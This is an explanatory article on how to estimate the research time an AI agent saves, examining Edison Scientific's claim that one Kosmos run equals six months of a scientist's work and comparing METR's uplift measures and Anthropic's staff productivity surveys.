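# Estimating how much human research time an AI research agent saves, and why users' own estimates are unreliable

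## The claim that one AI run equals six months of research

An AI research agent is software built on large language models that carries out many steps of a research project with little supervision, including searching the literature, analysing data and writing up the findings. Companies that make these agents often express an agent's output as weeks or months of a scientist's work. These figures are estimates. A scientist who gives a job to an agent does not normally also do it by hand, so nobody observes how long that would have taken.

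The most fully documented public figure is for Kosmos, an agent that the San Francisco company Edison Scientific released on 5 November 2025. In the company's launch post, *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) said that a single run does as much work as a doctoral or postdoctoral scientist does in six months. Edison sells the runs, which cost $200 each at launch. Rodriques and Hinks called that price heavily discounted, and academics got some free use.

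Edison launched that day as a commercial spinout of FutureHouse, a nonprofit that set out in 2023 to build an "AI scientist". In *Announcing Edison Scientific*, Rodriques and White (2025) explained that they wanted investors to fund building and selling a product and philanthropists to fund basic research, and that they would run both organisations for the time being. The estimate therefore came from people with something to sell, though they also published enough about their method for outsiders to examine it in detail.

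### What happens in a run

A scientist gives Kosmos a research objective in ordinary language and a dataset of up to about 5 gigabytes. The software then works in rounds called cycles, according to *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), a technical report with the same title as the launch post. In each cycle, it starts up to ten tasks in parallel and assigns each one to a copy of one of two agents. One agent writes and runs analysis code in a notebook, a document that keeps code and its results together. The other finds and reads scientific papers. One agent's work on one task is called a trajectory.

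At the end of each cycle, the software adds summaries of all the outputs to a shared store, which Edison calls a "world model", and then queries it to propose tasks for the next cycle. The store is needed because a language model can take in only so much text at once. Earlier agents of this type lost coherence after a limited number of steps, but with the world model, a result from the second cycle can still influence a task in the eighteenth.

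A run lasts up to 12 hours. On average, it includes 166 analysis trajectories, which execute 42,000 lines of code in total (about 250 each), and 36 literature trajectories, which cover 1,500 papers (about 40 each). Once the software classes the objective as complete, it writes three or four reports in which each statement cites a notebook or a paper.

In one run on ageing, a research group wanted to know what makes neurons in the entorhinal cortex vulnerable. Tau, a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease, first builds up in this region of the brain. The group supplied measurements of gene activity in brain cells from mice aged 6 to 28 months. An early analysis found that a gene called *Atp10a* was more active in entorhinal neurons than in neurons from a more resilient region. A literature search showed that the gene produces a flippase, a type of protein that helps keep the two faces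 of a cell's membrane different. Further analysis showed that the gene's activity fell with age. Kosmos then tested whether other flippases made up for the loss, and found that nine of them declined too. It finally proposed that ageing neurons expose a molecule on their surface that acts as an "eat me" signal to the brain's immune cells.

Before that run, people had dissected the mouse brains, sequenced the tissue and labelled the cell types. Afterwards they had the data analysis agent test the claim again on the same data, then on another group's mouse data and on data from human Alzheimer's cases. For a different run, on the order of events in Alzheimer's disease, the team compared the write-up from cycle 8 with the one from cycle 35 and found the earlier one more cohesive. They wrote new titles and summaries by hand and had the software produce a final report from them.

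Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge this labour. For three of the seven discoveries in the technical report, preliminary runs had gone in different directions depending on how people had processed the data beforehand. Experts also need a good deal of time to pick out the valuable findings after a run. The write-up of an average run contains three or four narratives of 25 claims each, or 75 to 100 claims in total. No automated method reliably shows which of them are accurate, new and important. Scientists also could not steer the 2025 version once a run had begun.

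### Where the six months came from

Edison supported its claim in three ways. It polled seven scientists who had supplied research objectives, and they estimated that reaching the same conclusions would have taken them 6.14 months on average. It also counted the papers and analyses in its runs, assigned a number of hours to each, and arrived at 4.1 months. Finally, it cited three runs that had reproduced existing human findings, and estimated that the original work had taken about 4 months in each case.

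The headline figure comes from the poll, which gives by far the highest of the three numbers. Rodriques and Hinks wrote that they had been very sceptical of the result at first, and that human estimates of time saved are "intrinsically suspect". They cited the other two numbers as reasons to believe the figure anyway.

Those two supports make it less likely that the seven enthusiastic users simply guessed too high. But all three numbers estimate roughly the same thing, how long a person would have needed to do what Kosmos did. None of them includes the hours people spent preparing the data and working through the results, so even if they agreed exactly, they would not show how much time a scientist saves by using Kosmos.

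### Work done and time saved

*Unaided time* is the number of hours a person would need to reach a result without the AI. *Assisted time* is the number of hours people spend when they do use it, including the hours that go into preparing data, prompting, checking and repairing. *Human-equivalent time* is the unaided time that somebody attributes to an AI's output. It is a gross figure, with no assisted time taken off, and Edison's six months is a figure of this sort. Two further quantities bring the assisted time in:

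- *net time saved* = unaided time for the result that people actually use − assisted time
- *speedup* = unaided time ÷ assisted time, for a stated set of tasks

Suppose a biologist wants to know which proteins differ between two sets of tissue samples, and would need 40 hours to find out alone. With an agent, the biologist spends 3 hours cleaning the data, 1 hour writing the objective, 6 hours checking the output and 2 hours repairing a faulty step. The assisted time is 12 hours, so the agent saves 28 hours, a speedup of 3.3.

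In a second version, the agent also investigates a dozen side questions, and repeating all of its work would take a person 200 hours. The biologist has no use for the side questions but must read through them to find that out, so checking takes 22 hours instead of 6, and assisted time rises to 28 hours. In a third version, the output is the same, but the one result the biologist keeps is simpler and would have taken only 20 hours by hand.

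| Case | Human-equivalent time of the whole output | Unaided time for the result used | Assisted time | Net time saved | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 40 h | 40 h | 12 h | 28 h | 3.3 |
| Many questions, one used | 200 h | 40 h | 28 h | 12 h | 1.4 |
| Many questions, a simple one used | 200 h | 20 h | 28 h | −8 h | 0.7 |

Human-equivalent time rises fivefold from the first row to the last, while the saving shrinks and then becomes a loss. The 200-hour estimate is correct for the work in the output, but it doesn't measure how much time the biologist saved.

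Real Kosmos runs can have the same kind of problem as the invented example. Rodriques and Hinks wrote that Kosmos certainly produces the equivalent of several months of human labour, but also that it "often goes down rabbit holes", following patterns that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant. They often run it several times on one objective to sample different lines of enquiry. If nobody uses anything from a run, its unaided time for the result used is zero and every hour of preparation and checking is a loss, however many months of analysis the run contained.

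The speedup for a scientist is the time the work would take unaided divided by the time the scientist spends when using Kosmos, meaning the hours spent on the data before the run and on those 75 to 100 claims afterwards. The 12 hours of a run belong in neither figure, because the scientist can sleep or do something else during them. Mitchener and colleagues take a month of work as 174 hours, so six months is 1,044 hours. Dividing that by 12 gives 87, but this doesn't mean that Kosmos makes a scientist 87 times faster.

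### Who relies on such figures

A laboratory deciding whether to buy runs needs to know how often a run produces something worth its full cost, including staff time. If a scientist's time costs, say, $60 an hour and each run takes 30 hours to prepare and check, the laboratory pays $1,800 in staff time for every $200 run, so the result must be worth $2,000 to cover the cost. Dividing the $200 launch price by 1,044 hours of work gives about 19 cents an hour. On that figure alone, any laboratory should buy as many runs as it can, but the figure leaves out staff time. Incyte (2026), a drug company that is embedding Kosmos in its research, announced that it and Edison would measure the effect on decision quality and on the long-term productivity of its drug pipeline, neither of which is a count of hours.

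Pillar VC, one of Edison's early backers, repeats the claim in its gross form, describing Kosmos as an AI scientist that "compresses months of research into a single run". Six weeks after the launch, Rodriques and White (2025) announced a first funding round of $70 million in *We Raised $70M to Accelerate Science*.

The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, an AI programme of nearly 300 research projects, aims to double the productivity and impact of American research and development within a decade, according to a summary of a Bloomberg report in AIAIAI.FYI's *Science* news feed. If a programme measured progress towards such a goal in human-equivalent months, it could appear to meet the goal while saving its scientists little time.

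The size of the speedup also matters to people who measure how fast AI is advancing, especially how much it speeds up AI research itself. If agents free a large part of AI researchers' time, better agents may arrive sooner, so a forecast can depend on whether the true speedup is 1.2-fold or 10-fold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates *time horizons*, the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. For GPT-5, a leading OpenAI model in 2025, METR's estimate at the 50% rate was about 2 hours 17 minutes, though Rodriques and Hinks gave it as roughly 4 hours. They argued that if their own estimate is right and one Kosmos run does six months of work, evaluations like METR's are probably too simple.

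Edison's six-month figure and METR's estimates conflict less than they seem to. Edison counted each analysis trajectory in a run as about two hours of work, a length it chose partly to match METR's estimates. By that count, a run is a couple of hundred short jobs, with the world model passing results from one to the next. A system can complete months' worth of short jobs without being able to do any single job that would take a person a week. Evidence that the whole run forms one long, coherent piece of reasoning would count against METR's picture, but adding up the hours for each job doesn't provide that evidence.

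### The claim since 2025

Edison replaced the original Kosmos system in May 2026. White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026), in *How We Built Kosmos*, call the 2025 version "Legacy Kosmos" and recall that it took one prompt and then worked for days, much longer than the 12 hours given in the technical report. The new version is a single persistent agent that writes whatever code it needs. It discusses the approach with the scientist, accepts feedback as it works and can send an email when a relevant paper appears. Rodriques (2026), in *Building AI-Native Biopharma*, announced that the old interface would stay available for a limited time.

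Neither announcement repeats or replaces the six-month figure, and Edison appears not to have withdrawn the claim or measured it again. In late November 2026, Edison Scientific's home page instead carried a testimonial from Tonio Buonassisi, a professor of mechanical engineering and a co-author of the 2025 technical report. He describes about 292 analysis trajectories within 24 hours and insights that a human team had missed "despite weeks of analysis". This is a softer claim than the original because it mentions both the AI's output and weeks of human work but doesn't equate them. *Announcing Edison Advances* (White, Skarlinski and Hinks, 2026) lists learning how to measure and assess AI scientists among the company's research aims.

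Other groups have since made the same kind of claim. Frontier's *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (2026), a summary of a November paper in *Nature Medicine*, describes OpenScientist, an open-source agent that ran analyses in minutes that its makers say take people months.

The six-month figure therefore applies to a version of Kosmos that Edison has since replaced, and it does not carry over to the new one. With the 2025 system, people did all their work before and after the run. A user of the successor also talks with it during the run, which adds to assisted time but may let the user catch a bad line of enquiry before it produces 25 claims that somebody has to check. Edison has published no figures on which effect is larger.

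## Deciding which quantity to estimate

Evaluators of the new Kosmos, or any other agent, have to choose which quantity to estimate before they collect data. A speedup is a ratio for a stated set of tasks, and people who start using an agent also start doing different tasks. For example, a scientist who used to run two analyses a week may now run twenty. An evaluator could reasonably estimate either how long the twenty would take by hand or how much time the agent saves on the original two. These estimates can differ severalfold even when both are correct.

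### Old tasks, new tasks and value

In a May 2026 note, METR distinguished three measures of *uplift*, the factor by which AI raises what a worker achieves. "Old tasks" are those a person would do on a typical day without AI. "New tasks" are those the same person chooses once AI is available, including any they still do by hand.

- *uplift on old tasks* = time the old tasks take without AI ÷ time they take with it
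- *uplift on new tasks* = time the new tasks would take without AI ÷ time they take with it
- *uplift in value* = value of what the person produces with AI ÷ value of what they produce without it, choosing their tasks freely in both cases

Value can mean profit, papers published or whatever else the person is trying to produce. When value has no natural unit, *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) expresses it as the extra hours a person would need to do equally well at pre-AI speeds, if they could choose any mix of tasks.

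In METR's example, a software engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

The old day's 4 documents and 4 pull requests took 8 hours without AI and would take 6 with it, so uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 6, or +33%. The new day's 4 documents and 8 pull requests take 8 hours with AI and would take 12 without it, so uplift on new tasks is 12 ÷ 8, or +50%. The increase in value depends on how well pull requests can substitute for documents. METR supposes that value equals the square root of documents × pull requests, which means code with no documents has no value. Under this assumption, value rises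 from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, or +41%.

Under some simplifying assumptions, the value figure always falls between the other two:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The engineer's choices limit how much AI could have raised the value of a day's work. With AI, the engineer could have produced a third more of everything in eight hours, or 5⅓ documents and 5⅓ pull requests, but preferred four documents and eight pull requests. That mix must be worth at least as much, so value must have risen by at least 33%. Before AI, the engineer could have finished two-thirds of the new mix in a day, but preferred four documents and four pull requests. Two-thirds of the new mix is therefore worth no more than the old day's work, so the full mix is worth at most 1.5 times as much. METR credits these inequalities to the economist Konüs, who derived similar limits for changes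 in the cost of living in 1924.

When AI speeds up one task a great deal, the limits are far apart. In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes an engineer 5 hours without AI and 1 hour with it, while a document always takes 1 hour. With AI, the engineer goes from 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day to 4 of each. The old work would take 4.8 hours with AI instead of 8, an uplift of 67%. The new work would take 24 hours without AI instead of 8, an uplift of 200%. Value rises by 124%, so there are three different figures for the same person using the same tool on the same working day.

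The argument assumes that the engineer divides the day well and knows how much AI helps with each task. It also assumes that doubling every output doubles the value. METR lists several ways these assumptions can fail. People act on the speedup they think they get, they may use AI today to be good at it next year, and there is no agreed way to divide work into tasks. Suppose the engineer in the first example wrongly believes that AI speeds up documents, and switches to six documents and four pull requests. That day takes 8 hours with AI and 10 without, so uplift on new tasks is 25%, below the 33% for old tasks. Value rises by 22%, less than either uplift.

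### Tasks that people do because they have become cheap

The gap between the measures comes from *task substitution*, in which people use AI to do work they would otherwise have left undone because it took too long. In the draft *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) imagines someone who spends 5 minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would have taken 8 hours by hand. Counting those reviews at 8 hours makes an 8-hour day look like about 16 hours of work. But nobody with that job spent 8 hours a day on literature reviews before, and Cunningham guesses that the real gain is much smaller than a doubling.

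The draft compares this to a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. A household that used to buy no gold now spends 1% of its income on gold objects. At the old price, it would have needed about twice its income to buy everything it now buys, but the machine has not made it twice as rich.

METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if it adds little value and a person does it only because AI has made it easy. The name comes from Cunningham's remark that AI has made a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota, whereas people tend to assume it has made all cars cheaper. Someone who would have bought a Toyota and now buys the Cadillac is better off, but by less than the difference in list price, because they were never willing to pay that difference.

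Cunningham and Whitfill give an example from their own experience. One of them began building personal apps with Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, once its underlying model could produce a working app at the first attempt. Each app would once have taken months and now takes minutes. But earlier models had already made apps much faster to build and he still hadn't built any, so the apps can't have been worth much to him. For a task like this, uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any factor, because it counts the full time saved on every app even though the user built none before.

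Even a small amount of such work can dominate an average. In a footnote to its survey of technical workers, METR (2026) gives the example of an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the other 36 hours are unchanged, the week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI. That is a speedup of 3.9, all of it from the website. The survey's respondents reported a larger median gain in speed (3x) than in value (1.4x to 2x), though METR had expected a wider gap.

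Kwa (2026) lists some barely useful code that colleagues at METR would not have written by hand, including a new statistical method for a project, made for one sanity check. Kwa points out that such work must have some value if people choose sensibly. Someone who spends an hour with AI on a task that would take 25 hours by hand presumably thinks the result is worth at least an hour of ordinary work, so each of those 25 hours is worth at least 4% of an ordinary one.

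METR (2026) found direct evidence that access to AI changes which tasks people are willing to do. In its study, which randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks the participants chose themselves, 30% to 50% of developers held some tasks back from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. Some of those may be Cadillac tasks and others may be important work that has become tedious to do by hand, and the study would miss both kinds.

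The overall gain therefore depends on more than the speedup on a task and the share of the day the task takes up. Suppose a task takes 10% of a person's time and AI makes it five times as fast. By Cunningham's calculation, total output rises by 8.7% if the person needs all their tasks in fixed proportions, by 17.5% if they keep spending 10% of their time on the task, and by 40% if they readily shift towards it. If the 10% is instead the share *after* they have adjusted to AI, the gain is 40% with fixed proportions and 8.7% if they readily shift towards the task.

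Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17%, but METR finds that their estimate mixes old and new tasks. Tamkin and McCrory took a standard list of job tasks, found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of them, weighted by wages, and applied the 80% time saving that a language model had estimated from actual conversations. The list describes old tasks, but the conversations cover tasks people chose to bring to Claude. Claude may well draft a particular memo in a fifth of the time, but it may not save proportionally as much time on the same person's invoices, reports and letters, which fall in the same category. METR therefore thinks 17% is probably too high.

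An experimenter can prevent substitution by assigning everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone worked on making the same program run faster, some with Anthropic's Fable 5 and others with its older Opus 4.6. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as the Opus group got in 8, a speedup of 1.8. This figure only compares the two models, because no group worked without AI. The pilot also can't show whether anyone would have chosen that task in an ordinary week.

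### What six months of an agent's work could mean

The time a person would need to repeat everything in a Kosmos run differs from the time they would need to reach its conclusions. To answer one question, a scientist would read the papers that looked most relevant and stop when they had enough, rather than read all 1,500. Edison estimated the time to repeat the activity at 4.1 months, from its count of papers and analyses, and the time to reach the conclusions at 6.14 months, from its poll.

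Surprisingly, the scientists' estimate is higher than the 4.1 months estimated for repeating the agent's steps. Repeating those steps is one way to reach the agent's conclusion, and a person who knew a shorter way would take it, so reaching the conclusion should take at most 4.1 months. Edison may have allowed too few hours for each step, or the scientists may have guessed too high. The scientists may also have imagined starting without knowing which steps to take and following dead ends that Kosmos had avoided. The poll doesn't show which explanation is correct.

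The value of the conclusion is another separate quantity. On the earlier assumptions, a run costs $2,000 including staff time, which is equivalent to about 33 hours of work. A scientist who knows what a run is like and buys one presumably expects a result worth at least that much. If the same scientist never thought the question was worth six months of work by hand, the result is worth less than six months, or 1,044 hours. The decision to buy is therefore consistent with any value between 33 and 1,044 hours, a thirtyfold range with six months at the top.

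Human-equivalent time and value can move in opposite directions. In Edison's poll, the estimated months rose with the number of cycles in a run. But Rodriques and Hinks found that longer runs were also more likely to end up chasing spurious correlations, and they expect value to start falling if a run is long enough. Mitchener and colleagues separately asked the scientists how many valuable findings each run had produced. That count reflects value more closely than the estimated months do, although one important finding can be worth more than ten minor ones.

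### Faster people, more people, or last week's work

The same ambiguity affects claims about whole organisations. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity uplift from a survey of its technical staff about a new model, Mythos Preview, without publishing what it had asked them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the figure could refer to several quite different things:

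- *Serial labour acceleration* is the factor by which everyone at the company would have to work faster, with no AI help, for the company to be as productive as it is now.
- *Parallel labour acceleration* is the factor by which the company would have to grow, by adding people with similar skills and knowledge but no AI help, to be as productive as it is now.
- *Current work acceleration* is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.

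Current work acceleration is uplift on new tasks for a whole company. Serial labour acceleration is close to uplift in value, because the faster staff could choose the work that suited them best.

Suppose ten scientists in a laboratory work a combined 400 hours a week. They spend half that time planning experiments, at one hour per plan, and half on analyses. AI cuts the time per analysis from 5 hours to 1, so the laboratory goes from 200 plans and 40 analyses a week to 200 of each. Assume that the value of their work follows METR's square-root formula.

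Last week's work would have taken 1,200 hours by hand, so current work acceleration is 3. Value has risen from √(200 × 40) = 89 to √(200 × 200) = 200, so the scientists would have to work 2.2 times as fast to produce the same value without AI, which makes the serial acceleration 2.2. The parallel acceleration depends on how well the laboratory would absorb new people. If each newcomer added half as much as an existing member because coordination takes time, the laboratory would need about 25 newcomers to match that value. It would then have 35 people, for a parallel acceleration of 3.5.

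A manager could also report the fraction of the laboratory's code that AI writes, but Greenblatt warns that it is hard to infer any of the accelerations from such a fraction. A figure of 90%, for example, does not necessarily mean a tenfold gain.

In April, Greenblatt guessed with low confidence that Anthropic's serial acceleration was about 1.55. If the true figure had been 4, Greenblatt's median forecast for the automation of coding would have dropped from four years away to about 1.3 years, so a forecaster who mistook current work acceleration for serial acceleration could be wrong by years. One reader of Redwood Research's post objected that even serial acceleration is an awkward notion. Sped-up people without AI would still write less code than ordinary people with it, and would do more of other things, so someone has to judge how two different bodies of work compare. The objection seems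 right, and it applies to any measure of value.

Estimates have since grown. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the labour uplift at Anthropic at very roughly 10x, near the 12x that staff report informally. The figure is serial, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed elsewhere, and Cotra thinks Anthropic probably could not have matched it no matter how many people it hired. Cotra inferred the estimate from the pace of Anthropic's overall progress, which also depends on computing power. The estimate draws on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

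### Matching the quantity to the decision

Choosing the wrong measure can leave a laboratory understaffed. Suppose the manager of the ten-person laboratory expects next year's workload to match the old one, 200 plans and 40 analyses a week. With AI, that work takes 240 hours a week, or six people. A manager who had heard that AI made the laboratory three times as fast might keep only four people, who would have 160 hours a week between them.

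If the laboratory would have answered the question anyway, someone deciding whether to buy a run only needs to know the net time it would save. Otherwise, the run saves no human work, and the buyer has to judge what the answer is worth.

| Decision | Quantity it needs | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a run | Value of the result used, set against the price and the assisted time | How many of our own hours would we have given for this result? |
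| Staffing a fixed programme of work | Uplift on old tasks | How long will the tasks already on our list take with AI? |
| Choosing between agents and new staff | Parallel labour acceleration | How many more people, without AI, would be as useful? |
| Tracking the pace of AI research | Serial labour acceleration | How much faster would researchers have to work, without AI, to achieve as much? |

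## Polling the users

The easiest way to estimate any of these quantities is to ask the people who used the agent, which is how Edison got its headline figure of six months. Edison also published the questionnaire it gave the scientists, but the wording leaves it unclear what kind of months they were estimating.

### What Edison asked

When Edison ran the poll, outsiders could not yet run Kosmos themselves. Each scientist sent in a research objective, and Edison's staff ran the system and returned the output. The staff then asked how long the scientist would have needed "to come to the same conclusion", as Rodriques and Hinks describe the question.

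The questionnaire in the technical report by Mitchener and colleagues is more elaborate. Edison first asked each scientist to recall an earlier claim of their own, similar in style and scope, and how long it had taken to produce once they had the data. The scientist then read the Kosmos report and counted the findings that seemed valuable. Edison also asked the scientist to imagine that their laboratory had received the data on 1 January, and to estimate how long it would typically need, working as usual without AI, to produce findings like those in the report. The estimate was in calendar time and included reading, thinking up ideas and running analyses. A separate question asked how many full-time staff would be working on the project.

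Calendar time can be very different from working time. A postdoctoral researcher who works on a project from January through June takes six calendar months, but if half of that time goes to teaching or another paper, the unaided time is three person-months. If the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff work on the project for the same six months, the unaided time is 10.2 person-months.

Edison would have had to multiply each scientist's two answers to get person-months. Neither the results nor the methods for that part of the technical report mention this step, so the published 6.14 could be in either unit. Rodriques and Hinks raise the problem for their comparison with existing research, where they ask what fraction of their time the original scientists had spent on it, but they don't raise it for the poll.

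Even if Edison did multiply, its examples may have raised the answers. The examples were 1, 1.25 and 1.7 full-time staff, so a scientist who would have done the work as a half-time side project saw no example below one.

The wording is another reason the poll gave a higher figure than the 4.1 months from Edison's count of papers and analyses. The scientists included time spent thinking up ideas, and perhaps weeks when nobody was working on the project, while the count covers only reading papers and running analyses.

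### How much seven answers can show

The seven answers averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49. For a sample of seven, the usual 95% interval is

6.14 ± 2.45 × 2.49 ÷ √7 = 6.14 ± 2.30, or about 3.8 to 8.4 months.

The 4.1-month figure lies inside this interval, so the gap between the two estimates could be due to chance in who happened to answer.

The interval shows how far the average answer might move if Edison polled seven other scientists like these. It doesn't cover errors that all of them share. If every user guesses twice the true time, the average answer will be about six months when the truth is three, and polling 700 users would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The seven were also beta testers who had suitable data and wanted to try the system, but the calculation treats them as a random sample.

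Mitchener and colleagues do not name the seven. Their statement of contributions lists ten co-authors of the technical report as having scientifically evaluated Kosmos's output. One is Hinks, who works at Edison and co-wrote the launch post. The abstract attributes the accuracy ratings to "independent scientists" but the time estimates to "collaborators". So most or all of the seven were probably co-authors of the paper that reported their answers. They knew their data better than any outsider would, but they also had an interest in the result.

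The technical report gives the mean and standard deviation but not the individual answers, which makes the result hard to interpret. If the seven scientists had answered 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10 months, the mean would be 6.14 and the standard deviation about 2.4. If five had answered 5 months, one 6 and one 12, the mean would be the same and the standard deviation about 2.6. In the second case, a typical user thinks Kosmos does five months of work, and one high answer has raised the mean by about a month.

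Each scientist also judged a run on their own objective. Some of the spread must come from real differences between projects and some from differences in how people estimate. Edison could have separated the two by asking two scientists about the same run.

### The "scaling law"

Edison also asked the scientists about shorter runs of 5 and 10 cycles. The evaluation was blind, presumably meaning that the scientists didn't know how many cycles each report had taken. Their estimates roughly doubled between 5 and 20 cycles. Rodriques and Hinks describe the increase as linear and call it one of the first "inference-time scaling laws" for scientific research, meaning a regular relation between how much computing a system uses while it works and how much work it does.

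The number of cycles quadrupled while the estimates only doubled, so the two are not proportional. If the estimate was 6.14 months at 20 cycles and half that, 3.07 months, at 5 cycles, a straight line through the two points gives:

- *increase per cycle* = (6.14 − 3.07) ÷ (20 − 5) ≈ 0.2 months
- *estimate at zero cycles* = 3.07 − 5 × 0.2 ≈ 2 months

On this line, a run that had done nothing would count as two months of work. Edison doesn't discuss this, so any explanation is an inference.

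The two months may reflect a real, fixed amount of startup work. A person needs weeks to get to know a dataset and its literature before finding anything, and Kosmos may do the equivalent in its first few cycles. Four separate 5-cycle runs on the same data would then replace much less human work than the 12 months that four three-month estimates add up to, because a person would have to learn the dataset only once.

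The scientists may also have had a rough idea of how long a project like this takes, given an estimate close to that for any respectable report, and adjusted it a little for the amount of material. Blinding would not prevent this, because they could still see how much the report contained, and the questionnaire told them that Kosmos had written it.

The relation may instead be a curve. An estimate that doubles when the cycles quadruple fits a square-root curve exactly, and that curve starts at zero. At 10 cycles, the curve predicts 4.3 months and the straight line 4.1, a difference too small to detect by polling seven people whose answers vary by months. At 80 cycles, however, the line predicts about 18 months and the curve about 12, so the poll gives little guidance on what longer runs would achieve.

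### What Anthropic asked its staff

AI companies also poll their own employees. Anthropic (2025), in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it raised their productivity by 50%. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a productivity gain of 20%.

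They also estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. That is about 16% of all their work. If the 50% gain includes these extra tasks, output rose from 100 to 150. The extra tasks account for about 24 of that 150, which leaves 126 for the rest, only about 26% above the old level. This is rough, because the respondents may have been thinking of shares of their time rather than their output.

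Anthropic acknowledges the survey's weaknesses. It got 68 responses by posting in internal Slack channels and 64 by messaging 207 people directly, a 31% response rate. People with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to respond. The survey was not anonymous, and respondents were rating their employer's product. As a rough check, Anthropic points to a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day when it adopted Claude Code. But that number can also rise if AI leads people to make many small changes they would once have skipped.

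Anthropic has published less about some later polls. According to METR, the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and the one for Mythos Preview polled 130 people on Slack. The fourfold uplift comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The figure is the geometric mean of the staff's answers, which varied widely. A geometric mean gives less weight to very high answers than an ordinary average does. For answers of 2x and 8x, the geometric mean is 4x and the ordinary average is 5x.

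In the Redwood Research post that objected to this undefined figure, Greenblatt also examined how much its meaning matters. If it means that the staff might as well be working four times as fast, Greenblatt estimates that overall AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, and that an uplift of about 5.3x would double the pace. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40x. The gap is so large that the two may well mean different things by "uplift". Greenblatt suggests that the survey may mostly capture "vibes", and thinks that well-informed employees who had thought about the question carefully would give a figure closer to 1.5x. Greenblatt wants Anthropic to publish the question and how long people spent on it, and ideally to have an outside organisation run the survey.

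Other evidence in the same system card suggests that quick answers tend to be too high. In a separate survey of 18 employees, one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four saw a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked the question through with the respondents, because that had happened with the previous model. It also followed up on several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each time, the contribution was real but smaller than first thought, or of a different kind.

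The estimate has risen from 4x in April to the 12x that staff now report informally. Without a fixed question, it is hard to know how much of that rise comes from better models and how much from people measuring something else.

### When respondents have more to go on

Edison's scientists had to imagine the unaided time, and Edison reported no record of their assisted time. A poll is more informative if the evaluator measures at least one of these times.

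*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a research task took with AI assistance. Over five weeks in late 2025, 13 climate scientists used an assistant built on Google's Gemini models to write a report on the stability of a system of Atlantic currents that helps regulate the climate. The software logged 46 hours and 33 minutes for the whole group, excluding any reading or proofreading done elsewhere. All 13 scientists also co-wrote the study.

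Afterwards, seven of them estimated that the assistant had made the work 2 to 3 times as fast, and four said more than 10 times. Nine also estimated how many hours a comparable report would take without AI, and most of them said 100 to 200. Dividing those hours by the logged time gives a speedup of 2.1 to 4.3. A speedup of more than 10 for the whole group would require at least 465 hours. The same people therefore gave quite different estimates for one project, depending on whether they were asked for hours or for a multiple.

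They also did not all count the same hours. The lowest answer, 16 hours, came from a scientist who counted only their own part of the report, which had taken 2 hours with the assistant. That is an eightfold speedup, but anyone who took 16 hours as an estimate for the whole report would conclude that AI had made the work slower.

For short tasks, people can do the work with and without the agent before estimating how long each takes. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 45 readers analysed genetic cases by their routine method, with the DeepSeek chatbot and with a specialised agent called ClinGeX. They then estimated their average time per case for each method. The study used these estimates for its main comparison because computer timestamps might have included breaks and unrelated work. The readers could still misremember, but they had at least done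 the unaided work. Few scientists would do the same for a Kosmos run, since repeating it unaided could take six months.

Sometimes the estimate comes only from the people who did the project. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) reports a project that took about ten days at eight hours a day, and estimates that the same work would take a full-time doctoral student about six months. That is 80 hours instead of 1,044, a 13-fold speedup. The paper calls its estimates conservative but states that the six-month figure is not based on any measurement.

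### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

METR ran a much larger and more careful survey between February and April 2026. Its 349 respondents included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers.

METR asked one question about speed, which gave the median of 3x, and three about value, with medians from 1.4x to 2x. It asked about value in three ways so that it could compare the answers:

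- how many months people would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them
- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI

These questions should give related answers. Someone who would have needed two months should say they would have produced about half the value in one month, but METR found a meaningful gap between the answers on months and on fractions. It also expected people to give a higher number for copies than for months, because people working together lose time to coordination, but the answers did not clearly show this. The different measures of value were only moderately correlated. People seem to have a general sense that AI makes their work more valuable, but no precise figure in mind.

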